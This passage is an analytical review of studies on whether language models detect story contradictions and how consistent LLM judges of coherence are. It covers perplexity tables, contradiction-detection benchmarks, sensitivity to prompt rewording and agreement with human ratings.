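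### Setting and character

De Langis and colleagues report that the models were more sensitive to violations of setting than to violations of character, while human readers showed no such difference. They infer that the models may rely more on general knowledge about restaurants or deserts than on what the story has established about a character, though their own figures make this less certain.

The perplexity result depends on how one measures the increase. These are the average perplexities of the target sentence in the original stories, for four of the models:

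| Model | Character: coherent → contradictory | Ratio | Setting: coherent → contradictory | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.5 → 11.3 | 1.74 | 22.1 → 35.8 | 1.62 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.3 → 11.7 | 1.86 | 16.0 → 31.3 | 1.96 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 6.1 → 13.3 | 2.18 | 14.5 → 27.6 | 1.90 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 12.1 → 22.3 | 1.84 | 39.8 → 84.3 | 2.12 |

The two kinds of conflict raise perplexity by similar ratios, and each kind has the higher ratio in two of the four models. The absolute rise is much larger for setting conflicts, but the target sentences in those stories were harder to predict even in the coherent version. Because perplexity is exponential in surprisal, equal increases in surprisal multiply it by the same factor, which produces a larger absolute rise when perplexity starts higher.

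The classifiers did better on setting than on character, even though they had only 10 setting pairs to learn from, compared with 15 for character. With so few stories, though, one or two unusual pairs could produce the difference.

The human comparison is weaker still. Thirty readers took an average of 1,968 milliseconds over the target sentence in setting stories and 1,914 in character stories, a difference well within chance. These averages combine coherent and contradictory versions, so they don't show how much a contradiction slowed readers. If readers took 1,800 milliseconds over a coherent setting sentence and 2,000 over a contradictory one, but 1,890 and 1,910 over the equivalent character sentences, setting contradictions would slow them ten times as much, yet both averages would be 1,900. The researchers did not test whether contradictions slowed readers more in one type of story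 than the other, because the reading experiment had too little data.

The two kinds of story also don't separate common sense from story tracking very cleanly. Detecting the problem with Tim's jeans requires keeping track of where he is going, and detecting the problem with Mary's cheeseburger requires general knowledge of what vegetarians eat. A better test would use a rule that holds only within the story, such as a restaurant's policy of turning away anyone not wearing jeans, because general knowledge would then lead to the wrong answer. De Langis and colleagues propose something similar, using fantasy worlds with their own rules.

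### Stronger models and longer stories

No published study seems to have rerun this experiment on current models. The closest test of stronger models is *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025), which planted contradictions in folk tales and other short stories. The researchers had a language model list facts from the first act of a story and rewrite the story with one of those facts reversed. They then joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. At least three people checked each result, and the researchers kept the roughly 70% in which a majority confirmed the contradiction. Half of the final test set is unaltered stories.

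The table shows how often people and models correctly decided whether a story contained a contradiction, in percent. Guessing would give about 50%.

| | Short stories (average 731 words) | Long stories (average 2,703 words) |
|---|---|---|
| English students | 76 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76 | 56 |
| o1, medium reasoning effort | 70 | 61 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 64 | 56 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57 | 53 |
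| Llama 3.1 8B | 50 | 48 |

The best model did as well as the students on short stories, but every model did poorly on long ones. The students' score is based on only 50 stories. More reasoning did not reliably help, and o1 got slightly worse on short stories as its reasoning effort increased.

People and models made different mistakes. The students mostly overlooked details, so they missed contradictions but rarely reported ones that weren't there. Models often treated a character's bluff, or magic in a fairy tale, as an error. A program that compared sentences two at a time for contradictions scored only 53%, because two sentences that seem to conflict on their own can be consistent once the reader knows what happened in between.

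Generated stories contain such faults. In one tale, a dragon's brothers wake him from a year-long sleep, and he chases a prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku's summary of the tale left out the waking, so the dragon seems to chase the prince in his sleep. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that contradictions in much longer generated stories mostly concern facts and time, and tend to appear near the middle. They also occur more often where the model was less certain of the next word, so its probabilities may help locate them.

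A contradiction can also be hard to tell from a twist. In an interactive version of *Alien* from *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026), the established facts place Dallas on the bridge, but the model puts him in a doorway and writes, "He's not on the bridge. He's here, waiting." The benchmark counts this as a contradiction because the story never explains how he got there. A reader could take it for a twist and expect the explanation later.

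Li and colleagues' automatic checker has to cite passages from the text as evidence for each contradiction it reports. An editor can check that evidence, which a rating of 5 out of 7 doesn't provide.

### When the question changes

A judge should give a text the same coherence rating when asked either of two equivalent questions. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested this with 25 LLM judges, several of them released in 2026. For coherence, each judge rated 250 summaries from SummEval on a scale of 1 to 5.

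Each judge rated every summary four times, twice under each of two wordings of the instructions. The repeats show how often a judge changes its rating even when the instructions stay the same. The effect of rewording is the further loss of agreement when the wording changes. Claude Haiku, for example, gave the same rating 99.8% of the time when the wording stayed the same, but only 79.2% of the time when it changed. Rewording therefore lowered agreement by 20.6 percentage points, changing the rating of about 52 of the 250 summaries.

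| Task | Average cost of rewording, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary, rated 1 to 5 | 18.1 |
| Whether a statement is true | 5.7 |
| Which of two answers people preferred | 4.5 |
| Which of two passages is more relevant | 3.4 |

These averages exclude judges that repeated their rating less than 90% of the time on identical prompts, because their agreement has less room to fall. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, gave the same coherence rating only 67% of the time when nothing had changed, so it is unstable even though rewording lowered its agreement by only a further 5.4 points.

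Much of the problem comes from the five-point scale, which leaves more room for slightly different answers than a yes-or-no question. When Bellibatlu and colleagues counted ratings of 4 and 5 as high and the rest as low, the drop for coherence shrank from 18.1 to 7.4 points. The scale therefore accounts for nearly three fifths of the effect, although a different dividing line would give a different share. Coherence still had the largest drop of the four tasks, but it was only slightly larger than the drop for truth.

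Most of the changed ratings moved by one point. A change that small matters little for an average over hundreds of summaries, but it can easily reverse the order of two summaries close in quality.

Newer judges are not always better. When the instructions were reworded, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 6 points on coherence and Llama 4 Scout lost 33. The study included no OpenAI models. Nobody independently checked that the instructions in every pair had exactly the same meaning, so some of these losses could reflect real differences between them.

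The judges also had trouble matching the experts' exact ratings. The best judge matched them for 45.2% of the summaries, while always answering 4 would have matched 34.8%. This measure is harsh because it treats a one-point miss the same as a four-point miss.

A two-point scale makes ratings steadier but doesn't make a judge better at detecting incoherence. Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the ratings into two levels after the judges had given them, and did not test a yes-or-no question about coherence. De Langis and colleagues asked such a question, but it did not improve their models' overall performance. They also averaged over 30 prompts, so the small rating differences they found are not due to the wording of any one prompt.

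Judges' scores can also agree less on coherence than on other qualities. In *Agenda-based Narrative Extraction* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 rated sequences of news articles. Their scores correlated at 0.88 for how well a sequence supported a given agenda and at 0.53 for coherence.

### Ranking generators and rating single stories

In *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?*, Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel (2024) had four language models rate 1,056 stories written by people and by older generators such as GPT-2. Three people had rated each story on coherence and five other qualities. The best judge, a 13-billion-parameter model called Beluga, ranked the generators almost as well as an individual human rater did. Its average Kendall's tau was 0.70, compared with 0.73 for people, and it reached 0.78 on coherence. When it ranked individual stories, its average tau was only 0.25, which,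 if there were no ties, would mean ordering about 62% of pairs the way the human raters did.

When Beluga rated the same stories three times with the same prompt, its coherence ratings had a reliability of 0.93, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.29 for the three human raters. A model's ratings can therefore be almost perfectly consistent and still be a poor guide to what readers think of a particular story. Giving Beluga the human raters' detailed guidelines lowered its agreement with them.

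Some of the weak agreement on single stories comes from unreliable human ratings. If their reliability is 0.29, even a judge that knew each story's true coherence would have a Pearson correlation of only about 0.54 with them (the square root of 0.29). For normally distributed scores, this is a tau of about 0.36. The estimate is rough because the reliability has a margin of error of 0.28, but it suggests that a tau of 0.25 is not as weak as it looks.

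Gemini 3 Flash, a newer judge, has a similar limit. *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) compared its ratings of 200 stories with the median ratings of three human raters. The Spearman correlation averaged 0.44 across four qualities, slightly above the 0.40 for a typical human rater. The correlation was lowest, at 0.34, for whether the story was logical, the quality closest to coherence.

Rankings are also less reliable when the generators are close in quality. In *NARRA-Gym for Evaluating Interactive Narrative Agents* (2026), LLM judges and people agreed that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the best at interactive stories, but agreed less about the models in the middle. The paper recommends using LLM judges for coarse screening and human checks for comparing models of similar quality.

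### Why severe damage is easier to detect

In the CHORD study, LLM judges responded strongly to contradictions. This is consistent with the small rating differences in the paired stories, because the study compared whole collections of passages with up to three contradictions in each, whereas a paired story has only one.

Averaging ratings over many stories makes a small effect easier to detect. Suppose a judge's rating of any text contains a random error with a standard deviation of one point, and a contradiction lowers the rating by 0.2 points on average, about as much as it did for Llama 3.1 8B. Given one intact story and one contradictory story, the judge would rate the intact one higher only 56% of the time. With 500 of each, the intact group would have the higher average 99.9% of the time. If the damage lowered the rating by four points, as thorough scrambling might, the judge would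 rate the intact story higher in 99.8% of single pairs.

Averaging over more texts removes only errors that vary from text to text. It won't correct a judge whose scores barely change when a text contains a contradiction, such as Qwen2.5 7B, or one that consistently scores one generator's style higher.

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, used LLM judges to check the coherence of models they had trained for an unrelated experiment. When training had ruined a model and it wrote strings like "and the and you, and The for", the judge gave it a coherence score of 0 out of 100. Two judges' average scores for groups of answers correlated at 0.933. But five judges agreed poorly on which individual answers to flag as scoring below 50, with a kappa of at most 0.36. One judge flagged 0.03% of answers and another flagged 7.16%.

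Showing a judge both versions at once makes damage easier to find. In *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) showed pairs of English texts to a compressed version of Qwen2.5 7B. One text in each pair was intact, and the other had been damaged by methods such as cutting, shuffling or repeating sentences. The model preferred the intact text 81.5% of the time, although the same model's ratings had barely separated the paired stories. The damage was cruder than in the stories, so the format can't explain all of the improvement. KC also used only ten original texts and did not report results for shuffling separately.

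The judge gave the same verdict in both orders for only 63% of the pairs. If there were no ties, the two percentages imply that every consistent verdict was correct. Discarding the verdicts that changed with the order would then have removed every error but left 37% of the pairs undecided. This method works only when there are two versions to compare, and someone checking a newly generated story usually has just one.
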